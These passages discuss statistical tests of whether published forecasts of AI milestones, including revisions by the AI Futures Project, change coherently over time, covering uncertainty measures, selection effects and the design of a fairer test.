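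Linear interpolation between these forecasts' published quantiles gives a probability of arrival by April 2030 of about 40% in December 2024, 50% in February 2025 and 44% in mid-2026, with a lower figure in between. None of these changes is large enough to look incoherent, but the swing out and back could be a sign of overreaction. Over many questions, the squares of a coherent forecaster's changes should add up on average to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which measures the remaining uncertainty. Here *p*(1 − *p*) rose from 0.240 to 0.246, so the forecast moved several times without becoming more certain. The community's membership also changes, and new members can move its median even if nobody revises a forecast.

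A single series of revisions is weak evidence in any of these cases. A coherent forecaster who tracks 20 unrelated events, each at 5%, could have as much as an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them reach 50%, and readers are most likely to hear about that one. Three revisions in the same direction, like the AI Futures Project's in 2026, would happen one time in four even if each revision were equally likely to move the forecast earlier or later. The group's forecasts for different milestones also move together, because the same news about coding affects them all, so they count as roughly one test.

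Passing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster is accurate either. A forecaster who gives 5% to a nearly certain event, and never changes the figure until it happens, has made only one revision, and a revision of that size should occur 5% of the time. A fairer test would record many forecasters' probabilities every few months, including those that never changed. The forecasts would be for fixed dates and would cover milestones that depend on different things, such as chip supply, regulation and mathematics.
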